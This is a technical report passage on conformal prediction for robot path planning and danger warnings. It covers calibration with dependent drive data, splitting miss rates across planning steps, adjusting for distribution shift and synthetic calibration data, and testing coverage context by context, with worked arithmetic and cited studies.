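Suppose an engineer has ten drives of 1,000 frames each, and every frame in a drive has the same score (own arithmetic). For a 5% miss rate, the formula picks the 9,501st smallest of the 10,000 scores, which is the score of the worst drive. A new drive scores higher than all ten with probability 1/11, and then every one of its frames is a miss. The miss rate is therefore 9.1% instead of the intended 5%. Coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points if the frames were independent.

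Real drives are less uniform. For m drives of L frames, survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent frames as

m × L / (1 + (L−1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between misses in the same drive. With 60 drives of 1,000 frames, this comes to about 595 for a correlation of 0.1 and 120 for a correlation of 0.5 (own arithmetic). Longer drives barely help, because the result can never exceed m/ρ.

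These figures describe how precisely an engineer can estimate a miss rate. They don't reduce the minimum number of drives needed for a distribution-free guarantee, which must hold even when all frames in a drive are identical. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% on new drives therefore takes at least 19 drives, however many frames each contains (own derivation). *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) cites methods for such nested data, including one by Lee and colleagues with a finite-sample guarantee for cases from new groups. A simpler solution is to keep one example per drive, as Luo and colleagues did with the nuScenes scenes.

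Even the drive can be too small a unit. If 40 rainy drives all took place during two storms, an engineer may learn little from them about a third storm.

### Splitting the miss rate over a plan

A robot that plans a path through a crowd needs its predictions to hold at every step of the plan. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this that treats each recorded trajectory as one independent example.

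1. Train a model to forecast the positions of nearby pedestrians over the next T time steps.
2. For each step, compute the distance between forecast and actual position in every calibration trajectory.
3. Set a separate threshold for each step, using a miss rate of α/T.
4. Plan a path that stays outside a circle around each forecast position. The radius is the threshold plus a safety distance.
5. Carry out the first step of the plan, observe the pedestrians again, and repeat.

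The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if each of T steps has a miss rate of at most α/T, the whole trajectory has a miss rate of at most α. The robot then avoids collisions with probability at least 1−α, provided that the planner finds a permissible path at every step and the pedestrians don't react to the robot.

The split requires a lot of data. With 20 steps and a 5% target, each step gets 0.25%, and a finite threshold requires at least 1/0.0025 − 1 = 399 trajectories (own arithmetic). The table compares this with a method that gives each trajectory a single score, its largest error at any step.

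| Steps in the plan | Miss rate per step | Trajectories needed, split miss rate | Trajectories needed, worst-step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 399 | 19 |
| 30 | 0.17% | 599 | 19 |
| 60 | 0.08% | 1,199 | 19 |

Splitting is also more cautious than necessary, because a forecast that is wrong at one step is usually still wrong at the next. Lindemann and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated groups of three pedestrians, with 2,000 calibration trajectories, 20 steps and a target miss rate of 5%. The pedestrians stayed inside every region in 498 of 500 test trajectories, a miss rate of 0.4%. The expected rate would be about 0.25% if misses at different steps always coincided, and about 5% if they never did (own arithmetic).

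Their second test shows how a shortage of trajectories weakens the guarantee. In CARLA, a driving simulator that generates data in real time, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in runs of 30 seconds, or 60 planning steps. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, splitting the 5% miss rate over all 60 steps would have set each threshold at the largest recorded error (own arithmetic). Citing the limited data, the researchers split it over 30 steps instead, so over all 60 steps the thresholds support a miss rate of 10% rather than 5%.

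They also used the smallest threshold found at any time for each forecast horizon, and let the planner violate its distance constraint for a penalty, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the controller they tested. That controller broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs.

### One score for the worst step

Most later planners use the worst-step score. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), for example, scores a trajectory by the largest distance between forecast and actual position at any step. The ordinary rank formula then applies to whole trajectories, so a longer plan doesn't raise the minimum of 19 calibration trajectories.

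The drawback is that every step gets the same radius. Suppose the typical forecast error grows from 0.1 metres at the first step to 2 metres at the twentieth. The late steps then determine the threshold. If it is 4 metres, the robot keeps 4 metres away from a pedestrian's predicted position even at the first step, where the forecast is typically off by only 0.1 metres.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing each error by a constant for its time step before taking the maximum. If the constants equal the typical errors, 0.1 metres at the first step and 2 metres at the twentieth, a threshold of 2 gives radii of 0.2 and 4 metres. The guarantee holds for any constants chosen without using the calibration trajectories, but estimating good ones requires additional data.

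Scaling doesn't restore the split method's stronger guarantee for individual steps. Suppose the car passes a pedestrian at step 12. The split method limits the miss rate at that step to 0.25%. The worst-step score only limits the miss rate over the whole trajectory to 5%, and all of those misses could happen at step 12.

### When the robot changes what it predicts

Pedestrians react to cars, so trajectories recorded around a cautious driver may not describe how they move when a car uses the resulting thresholds to drive closer. They may step aside or stop. Lindemann and colleagues assume that pedestrians' behavior doesn't change in this way, which they consider approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. This is less of a problem for a warning system if the robot's behavior isn't changed until the alarm sounds. Feldman and colleagues' backup controller, for example, didn't intervene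 before then.

Collecting new data after each change doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new thresholds change the robot's behaviour again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore add a margin for the next change. They start with a radius known to be safe, run the robot repeatedly, and compute the threshold q from the new trajectories. The next radius is

q + β × (largest change in the robot's controls),

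where β limits how far other agents' paths can shift per unit of change in the controls. The next controls depend on the radius, so the researchers also derive a simpler rule. If q is at most the current radius r, the next radius is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ),

where κ limits how many metres the other agents' paths can shift for each metre of change in the radius. In a test with quadcopters, r was 8 metres, q was about 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres.

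In the first simulation, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the forecast did not account for this reaction. Coverage fell to near zero for two methods with a threshold fixed at the start. Recalibrating after each change without the extra margin also gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, though it recovered once the radius settled. With the margin, coverage stayed at or above the 90% target while the radius shrank.

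Leaving the predicted region does not always mean a collision. In the quadcopter test, none of the methods caused a collision, with or without a margin. The researchers attribute this to the other five quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The researchers calibrated a threshold for each of the five and used the largest. This guarantees 90% coverage for each quadcopter but only 50% for all five at once (own arithmetic). Measured coverage was above 90%. The radius also settled at about 1 metre, although the paper's convergence theorem requires κ to be below one third.

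Each round needs fresh data. The researchers used 1,000 runs per round for the car and 200 for the quadcopters. Their correction for an unlucky calibration set uses Hoeffding's inequality, so a 10% miss rate at 95% confidence requires at least 150 runs, compared with 29 under the exact binomial calculation. Either number is manageable in a simulator, but a car on public roads would need a new calibration set after every update that changes how it drives.

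The margin also relies on β being finite, meaning that small changes in the car's driving cause only small changes in the pedestrian's path. This may not hold for a pedestrian at the kerb, because a slight difference in the car's speed can decide whether they cross or wait.

### A different mix of known weathers

Moving a robot to a rainier region changes the mix of conditions even if its errors in rain stay the same. For the car in the earlier example, which misses 40% of outcomes in rain, the average miss rate rises from 5% to 16.7% if rain goes from 10% to 40% of drives (own arithmetic).

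Bhattacharyya and Barber correct for such a change by reweighting. If group k has n_k calibration examples and will make up a share q_k of future cases, each of its examples gets weight q_k/n_k. The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1−α. Coverage under the new mix is then at least

1 − α − max(q_k/n_k),

where the maximum runs over the groups in the calibration set.

Suppose the log contains 900 dry drives and 100 rainy ones, and 40% of drives in the new region are rainy. Each rainy drive then has a weight of 0.4%, six times that of a dry one, and the guarantee falls from 95% to 94.6%. If the log had only six rainy drives, each would have a weight of 6.7%, and the guarantee would fall to 88.3% (own arithmetic).

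In a simulation with an 80% target, coverage fell about as much when only one group had a single example as when every group did. Bhattacharyya and Barber deliberately placed the small group's scores near the threshold, and they expect the typical loss of coverage to depend more on the average group size.

The engineer needs to know the new mix of weather but doesn't need any outcomes from the new region. Estimating the mix from m randomly sampled weather records lowers coverage by at most a further 1/(m+1), or 0.1 percentage points for 999 records. The guarantee is still an average over the new mix, so it doesn't replace a separate threshold for rain. It also assumes that rain in the new region resembles rain in the log.

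### Weather missing from the calibration set

Reweighting can't provide information about a weather condition with no recorded examples. Bhattacharyya and Barber's method gives such a group an infinite score, in effect counting all of its cases as misses. If fog is missing from the log and makes up 3% of future drives, the miss rate across the other conditions must be about 2.1% to keep the overall miss rate at 5% (own arithmetic). If fog makes up more than 5% of drives, the threshold is infinite. If it makes up less, the prediction sets may still miss every outcome in fog.

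Any stronger claim about new conditions requires an assumption about how much they differ from the old ones. Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on that difference. If the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new scores is at most d, the miss rate can rise by at most d, so an engineer who wants a miss rate of α calibrates at α − d. The calculations below are this report's own and use a 5% target.

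| Distance d | Miss rate to calibrate at | Smallest calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 4% | 24 |
| 3% | 2% | 49 |
| 4% | 1% | 99 |
| 5% or more | none left | no finite threshold |

A plan that splits its miss rate over 20 steps needs 999 trajectories at a distance of 3%, because each step gets only 0.1%.

A distance of 5% is easy to reach, for example if one drive in twenty takes place in fog and fog produces scores never seen in other weather. The limit also has to come from another source, because the old calibration set contains no information about it.

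An engineer might instead assume that new conditions shift every score by at most a fixed amount ε, say half a metre. Adding ε to the threshold preserves coverage without more examples. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this kind of margin for a reacting pedestrian.

Adaptive conformal prediction avoids such limits by adjusting the threshold during operation, based on whether recent outcomes fell inside their prediction sets. Rahaman and colleagues point out that it guarantees coverage only on average over time. A warning system would have to miss some dangers before the method could correct a threshold that was too lax.

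### Synthetic calibration data

Rahaman and colleagues propose generating the missing calibration data. Their method assumes that a quantity the robot can measure, such as traffic density or visibility, describes how conditions differ.

1. Collect trajectories under several values of this number.
2. Train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate forecast errors for any given value.
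3. During operation, measure the current value and generate several hundred synthetic errors.
4. Compute the worst-step threshold from them, and increase it to allow for the difference between synthetic and real errors.
5. Plan a path that stays clear of the resulting regions.

They tested this in ORCA, a simulator of moving agents that avoid one another. A vehicle drove along a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, whose destinations shifted further sideways in each of ten environments. They measured the agents' average sideways speed. They trained the diffusion model on five of the environments, and four of the other five had shifts between those used in training. The target miss rate was 10%.

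| Calibration data | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | None | Frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned only once |
| Synthetic | None | Some safety violations |
| Synthetic | Estimated from test data | Target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments |
| Synthetic | Calculated from a theoretical bound | Target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments |

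Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate alone wouldn't show that the prediction regions were valid.

The results support the idea for small, smooth changes between known environments. The experiments didn't include a new kind of condition, such as fog after training in clear weather, or a real robot. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, planning took less than half a second per step, which the researchers consider fast enough for real-time use, although the simulator advances by only an eighth of a second per step.

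### What real data the correction needs

A thousand synthetic errors are easy to generate, but if the generator is inaccurate, they give a precise estimate of the wrong threshold. The guarantee therefore depends on a valid bound on the generator's error, and the methods Rahaman and colleagues give for finding that bound use real data.

One method compares the synthetic errors with a few trajectories from the new environment. Another calculates a theoretical bound from the diffusion model's prediction error, measured on a small validation set from the new environment. If no such data exist, both methods can use data from the most similar known environments, but the guarantee then assumes that the generator is no worse in the new environment than in those environments.

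Adding the theoretical bound to the threshold, as the tests do, also does not guarantee the target coverage. The bound limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. The guarantee would need a limit on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the largest amount by which any score must move. If 1% of scores move by 10 units and the rest do not move, the 2-Wasserstein distance is 1 and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 10. An engineer can get a valid guarantee by adding ten times the bound and calibrating at a miss rate one percentage point lower, because at most 1% of scores can move by more than ten times the 2-Wasserstein distance (own derivation).

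A few real trajectories also give a poor estimate of the largest movement. If 5% of runs in a new environment produce extreme errors, a sample of 20 runs has a 36% chance of containing none of them (own arithmetic). But with 29 independent runs from the new environment, the engineer could calibrate on those directly, without a generator, and have 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10%. Synthetic data are therefore most useful when a robot meets many intermediate conditions and engineers can collect real runs in only some of them.

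Path planners can calibrate on every recorded run, because engineers can measure forecast errors even when nothing eventful happens, but a warning system calibrated to catch dangers can calibrate only on runs that contain danger. To apply this approach to the system's danger scores, engineers would need recorded dangers under several conditions to train the generator, and more of them to measure the generator's error.

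## Coverage measured context by context

An engineer can check the claim that an alarm misses at most 5% of dangers in rain by counting its misses on dangers in rain that weren't used for training or calibration. This tests the installed threshold directly, so the result doesn't depend on which method set the threshold or whether that method's assumptions held. The test dangers must still be independent of one another and resemble those the alarm will encounter in use. They are also as scarce as calibration dangers, and none can be used for both testing and calibration.

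### Two misses in thirty tests

Suppose the alarm misses 2 of 30 dangers that occur in rain (the figures in this paragraph are this report's own calculations). The observed miss rate is 6.7%, but the exact 95% binomial confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 22.1%, so the result neither supports nor refutes the claimed 5% rate. An alarm with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would miss two or more of 30 dangers 45% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 15% would miss two or fewer 15% of the time.

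Even 30 tests without a miss couldn't support the manufacturer's claim of a miss rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence, because that takes at least 59 tests. Refuting the claim at that confidence would take at least five misses in the 30 tests. An alarm with a miss rate of 10%, twice the promised limit, would have five or more misses only 18% of the time.

The next table shows how many misses an engineer can allow and still claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. The last two columns show how often a good alarm passes.

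| Rainy dangers tested | Misses allowed | Alarm that misses 1% passes | Alarm that misses 2.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No result is enough | never | never |
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 22% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 32% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 40% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 53% |

With 59 recorded dangers, an alarm with half the promised miss rate still fails the evaluation 78% of the time. To be likely to pass, a manufacturer needs either many more recorded dangers or an alarm far better than its claim.

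### Twelve contexts at once

Testing many contexts makes it likely that at least one looks bad by chance. If an alarm misses exactly 5% of dangers in each of twelve contexts and the engineer tests 100 dangers per context, there is a 29% chance that at least one context shows ten or more misses (own arithmetic). To correct for this, the engineer can split the allowed error probability among the contexts, as in calibration. Each of the twelve intervals then needs 99.6% confidence, and the interval for 2 misses in 30 dangers widens to 0.2% to 30%.

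The correction isn't necessary if the engineer claims that all twelve contexts meet the 5% limit only after each has passed its own test at 95% confidence. If any context exceeded the limit, that context would have to pass by luck for the engineer to make the claim, which has a probability of at most 5% (own derivation). The correction matters when the engineer reports only the contexts that happened to pass, or singles out the worst. It also matters in calibration, where a manufacturer installs all the thresholds without testing them again.

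Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, simulate how low the lowest measured coverage among many groups would fall if every group's true coverage were exactly at the target, given the number of test examples in each. They report a collapse only if the observed minimum is lower than that. With 1,000 groups of 50 examples each and true coverage at a 90% target in every group, the lowest measured coverage is typically about 74% (own arithmetic).

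### Searching for the worst region

A list of named contexts can leave out the one where the alarm fails, such as low sun on a wet road, but an engineer can search for it.

1. Divide the test drives at random into a search half and a judging half.
2. On the search half, fit a small decision tree that predicts misses from speed, rain intensity, light and so on, with a minimum number of dangers in each region.
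3. Write down the boundaries of the region with the highest miss rate.
4. Count dangers and misses in that region in the judging half, and compute the exact interval.

The second half of the data is needed because a search across many regions is likely to find one with a high miss rate by chance. If an engineer looks at 100 separate regions of 30 dangers each and the true miss rate is 5% everywhere, there is a 79% chance that at least one region shows five or more misses (own arithmetic). That region's expected miss rate in fresh data would still be 5%. Because the engineer fixes the region boundaries before looking at the second half, the interval from that half needs no correction for the search.

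This procedure uses up data quickly. If there are 600 test dangers and the worst region holds a tenth of them, the judging half contains about 30 from that region, so the result is inconclusive, as in the example above. Finding no bad region is even weaker evidence, because the search covers only regions that a small tree can describe.

### Slippery ground in a camera image

Simulations avoid this shortage because researchers can rerun them as often as they like. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) measures coverage separately for a simulated robot on normal and slippery ground. The robot predicts its position and velocity one time step ahead, and the prediction region should contain the true result 90% of the time. The motion model fits normal ground, but on slippery ground the robot moves and accelerates 1.3 times as much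 as the model predicts.

The robot's camera labels each pixel, for example as obstacle or ice. A neural network compresses the labelled view of the ground ahead to six numbers. A decision tree then uses those numbers, the robot's velocity and its commanded acceleration to sort situations into groups with similar errors, and each group gets its own threshold. The researchers used 70% of the calibration data to build the groups and the rest to set the thresholds.

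The table shows the ranges over four flat maps. Region size is the median volume relative to that of the smallest region with the same shape and centre that would reach 90% coverage. A run succeeded if the robot reached all its goals without a collision.

| Calibration | Coverage, normal | Coverage, slippery | Size, normal | Size, slippery | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0–33% |
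| Single threshold | 100% | 62–72% | 40–53 | 0.7–0.9 | 0% |
| Groups without the image | 100% | 89–91% | 58–61 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Groups with the image | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.1 | 1.1–1.2 | 100% |

Using the image closed the coverage gap and made the regions on normal ground about fifty times smaller. This required no data from the test map, whereas the single threshold was calibrated on that map. The safety benefit is harder to isolate because the version without the image also avoided every collision, although it drove more slowly on most maps. Even with all 30 runs on a map successful, the collision rate there could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence (own arithmetic).

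Marques and Berenson repeated the coverage test with a more realistic simulated camera at a snow-covered road junction. Coverage on ice was 90% to 91% with groups and 86% to 93% with a single threshold. The simulated ice was equally slippery everywhere, unlike real ice. The theorem covers one step at a time within each group of the tree, so it doesn't extend to the planned path. The researchers also warn that some tree settings lead to too little coverage.

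### Free motion and contact

When a robot pushes a peg into a hole, the errors differ depending on whether the peg moves freely or slides along an edge. Marques, Popov and Berenson (2026), in *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces*, therefore calibrated by the type of contact after the next movement. That type isn't known yet, so the method tries each possibility in turn, as in calibration by outcome label. A decision tree also divides situations by the robot's state and command.

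The study simulated two tasks with a 90% coverage target: steering a marble through six sections of a tilting maze and inserting a peg. It used 124,000 to 165,000 calibration movements for each maze section and 70,000 for the peg task.

| Task and contact | Single threshold | Calibrated by contact |
|---|---|---|
| Marble, free | 76.4% | 90.0% |
| Marble, at a wall | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| Marble, in a corner | 99.0% | 90.6% |
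| Peg, free | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| Peg, touching at a point | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Peg, touching along an edge | 93.1% | 90.3% |

Both single-threshold rows average near 90% coverage overall, so a test of marginal coverage would not have revealed a problem. Calibrating by contact type made the regions about 40% larger on average (own calculation). Within single maze sections, coverage by contact type ranged from 88.6% to 92.4%.

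With contact-aware calibration, the marble reached its goal in 91% of runs and fell into a pit in 9%, compared with 71% and 16% with a single threshold (averages calculated for this report over the six maze sections). The peg was inserted in 78% of runs with contact-aware calibration and 48% with a single threshold. A variant of the contact-aware method measured errors from the nearest predicted position instead of the fourth nearest. It also met the coverage target for every contact type listed for the peg, and its regions were a fifth smaller, but it inserted the peg in only 20% of runs. Marques and colleagues suggest that its irregular regions were harder for the planner to work with. In the hardest maze section, the marble still fell in 27% of runs with the main method, because 90% coverage of each next step does not limit the chance of a fall over a whole run.

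### Learned scores without separate thresholds

In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to set the nonconformity score from features of the situation, without dividing situations into separate contexts. In path planning, the network predicts a safety margin from features such as the width of the passage, and one calibrated offset corrects the margin everywhere. The researchers tested the method in five simulated environments with faulty sensing, such as laser beams that pass through glass.

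The robot succeeded in 91.5% of runs with the learned margin and 87.8% with a fixed calibrated margin. Kumar and colleagues report that the learned margin lengthened paths by 4.5% and the fixed one by 12.2%, though the path lengths they list give increases of 4.2% and 10.7% (own calculation). Success was lowest in narrow passages with both margins, at 89.6% and 85.2% respectively. The paper doesn't report coverage for individual environments, so it is unclear whether the learned score closed a coverage gap.

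One object detection study split coverage by object size. On three image datasets, its learned score roughly halved the width of the margins around predicted boxes while overall coverage stayed near 90%. Coverage was 94.2% for small objects and 84.7% for large ones, partly because the training targets were deliberately set lower for large objects. In a driving scene, large boxes often belong to the nearest vehicles, so accepting lower coverage for them to get narrower margins is questionable.

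The guarantee is also weaker than the paper claims. For classification, the paper replaces the usual ranked score with a weighted average of five neighbouring scores, three of which rank below it. It calls this conservative, but averaging in lower scores tends to lower the threshold. Coverage was between 88.0% and 89.9% on all five classification datasets, below the 90% target. The paper doesn't state the size of the calibration sets.

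### Classes with no coverage at all

The largest gap between average and conditional coverage comes from image recognition. Sharma and Dutta examined CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three vision-language models that classify images by matching them to text descriptions, without training on the specific task. They calibrated each model on ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target, then measured coverage by class on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same 1,000 classes.

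Marginal coverage on the drawings was about 86% for all three models, slightly below the target. But 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst classes had 0%. Chance alone would put almost no classes below 70%. Larger models were more accurate, but the share of classes below 70% stayed at 10% to 13%.

None of the researchers' measurements on photographs identified the failing classes in advance. A class's coverage on drawings correlated strongly with the model's accuracy on drawings of that class (about 0.7), but only weakly with coverage, accuracy or confidence on photographs of the same class (0.06 to 0.19). The next table shows the results when they tried to fix the problem for CLIP.

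| Method | Data from the drawings | Marginal coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | None | 86% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Separate threshold per class | None | 87% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered classes | None | 83% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Realigned scores | Unlabelled | 90% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Separate threshold per class | Labelled | 91% | 75% | 39.2 |

Separate thresholds set from photographs failed because the classes that are hard to recognise in photographs differ from those that are hard in drawings. Raising the target to 99.9% didn't help much either. The worst class reached 31% coverage, with prediction sets that averaged 453 of the 1,000 labels. Only labelled drawings fixed most of the problem, bringing the worst class to 75%. Sharma and Dutta describe this as still below the target, but with 50 test images per class, the worst of 1,000 classes would show about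 the same coverage by chance even if every class's true coverage met the target.

A car's rain threshold could fail in the same way in a different kind of rain, and an engineer would need labelled outcomes from that rain to find out.

### Fog, snow and night on the road

Many driving studies find that bad weather degrades perception. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), for example, finds that a vehicle detector detects fewer objects in rain and is least stable at night. These results identify conditions in which a detector gets worse, but they don't measure how often calibrated prediction sets contain the truth. Sound measurements of this coverage in rain, in fog or at night still seem to be missing for driving.

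The closest substitute is in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, which limits the share of objects that a camera detector overlooks. It uses conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that bounds the average of a loss instead of the probability of a miss. The loss is the fraction of objects missed in an image. The threshold is the highest detector confidence at which

(n × average loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

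where n is the number of calibration images. Even with no misses at all, this requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, the same minimum as before (own derivation).

The limit on missed objects was 20%. On DAWN, a set of real traffic photographs in bad weather, a single threshold missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a large set of driving images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the misses within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make a warning system useless.

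This detector could not meet a 5% limit on misses, because it never finds 11% to 18% of the objects at any confidence level the researchers considered, and more calibration images would not change that. Setting thresholds by weather also requires identifying the weather, and the camera-based estimators the researchers tried did not separate fog from other conditions. When they gave each miss a fixed weight relative to a false alarm, separate weather thresholds changed the weighted total of misses and false alarms by no more than 3% compared with a single threshold.

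### Gaps closed, and with how much data

Where the calibration data came from the same conditions as the test, separate thresholds closed most or all of the gap.

| Study and worst-covered context | Single threshold | Separate thresholds | Price | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marques and Berenson, slippery ground | 62–72% covered | 91–94% | Larger regions there, far smaller ones on normal ground | 176,000–242,000 movements |
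| Marques and colleagues, marble moving freely | 76% covered | 90% | Regions 41% larger on average | 124,000–165,000 movements |
| Marques and colleagues, peg moving freely | 83% covered | 91% | Regions 43% larger on average | 70,000 movements |
| *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, fog | 25% of objects missed | 19% | Up to 6.2 false alarms per image | About 130 images |
| Sharma and Dutta, worst class | 0% covered | 75% | Sets 47% larger | Over 15,000 labelled drawings |

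The effect of separate thresholds on the size of the prediction regions depends on how the errors are distributed. On slippery ground, a single threshold was too strict in one context and too loose in the other, so using a separate threshold for each reduced the overall volume. In the contact tasks, errors were larger in free motion, so its regions had to grow.

The robots' calibration sets are far larger than a few dozen dangers, but each movement on the flat maps lasts a twentieth of a second, so the 176,000 to 242,000 movements add up to only 2.5 to 3.4 hours of driving (own arithmetic). They were easy to collect because the researchers could place the simulated robot in any starting state and, as with path planners, needed no dangerous events. A real robot's movements would be far less independent, like the frames of a single drive. The fog thresholds come closest to a realistic size,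 with about 130 images, but their limit was a lenient 20%, and the images included ordinary traffic with no danger. None of these studies calibrated an alarm on a few dozen dangers per context.

Marques and colleagues leave the effect of calibration size to future work. Sharma and Dutta varied the number of labelled drawings. With five or fewer per class, the thresholds were infinite, because a 90% target requires at least nine examples for a finite threshold. With 15 per class, the worst class reached only about 53% coverage. The Beta law largely accounts for this (own arithmetic). When each threshold is the largest of 15 scores, the lowest true coverage among 1,000 classes is typically about 62%, and random variation in the test data lowers the measured minimum further. With ten weather contexts and 15 examples in each, the lowest true coverage would typically be about 84%.
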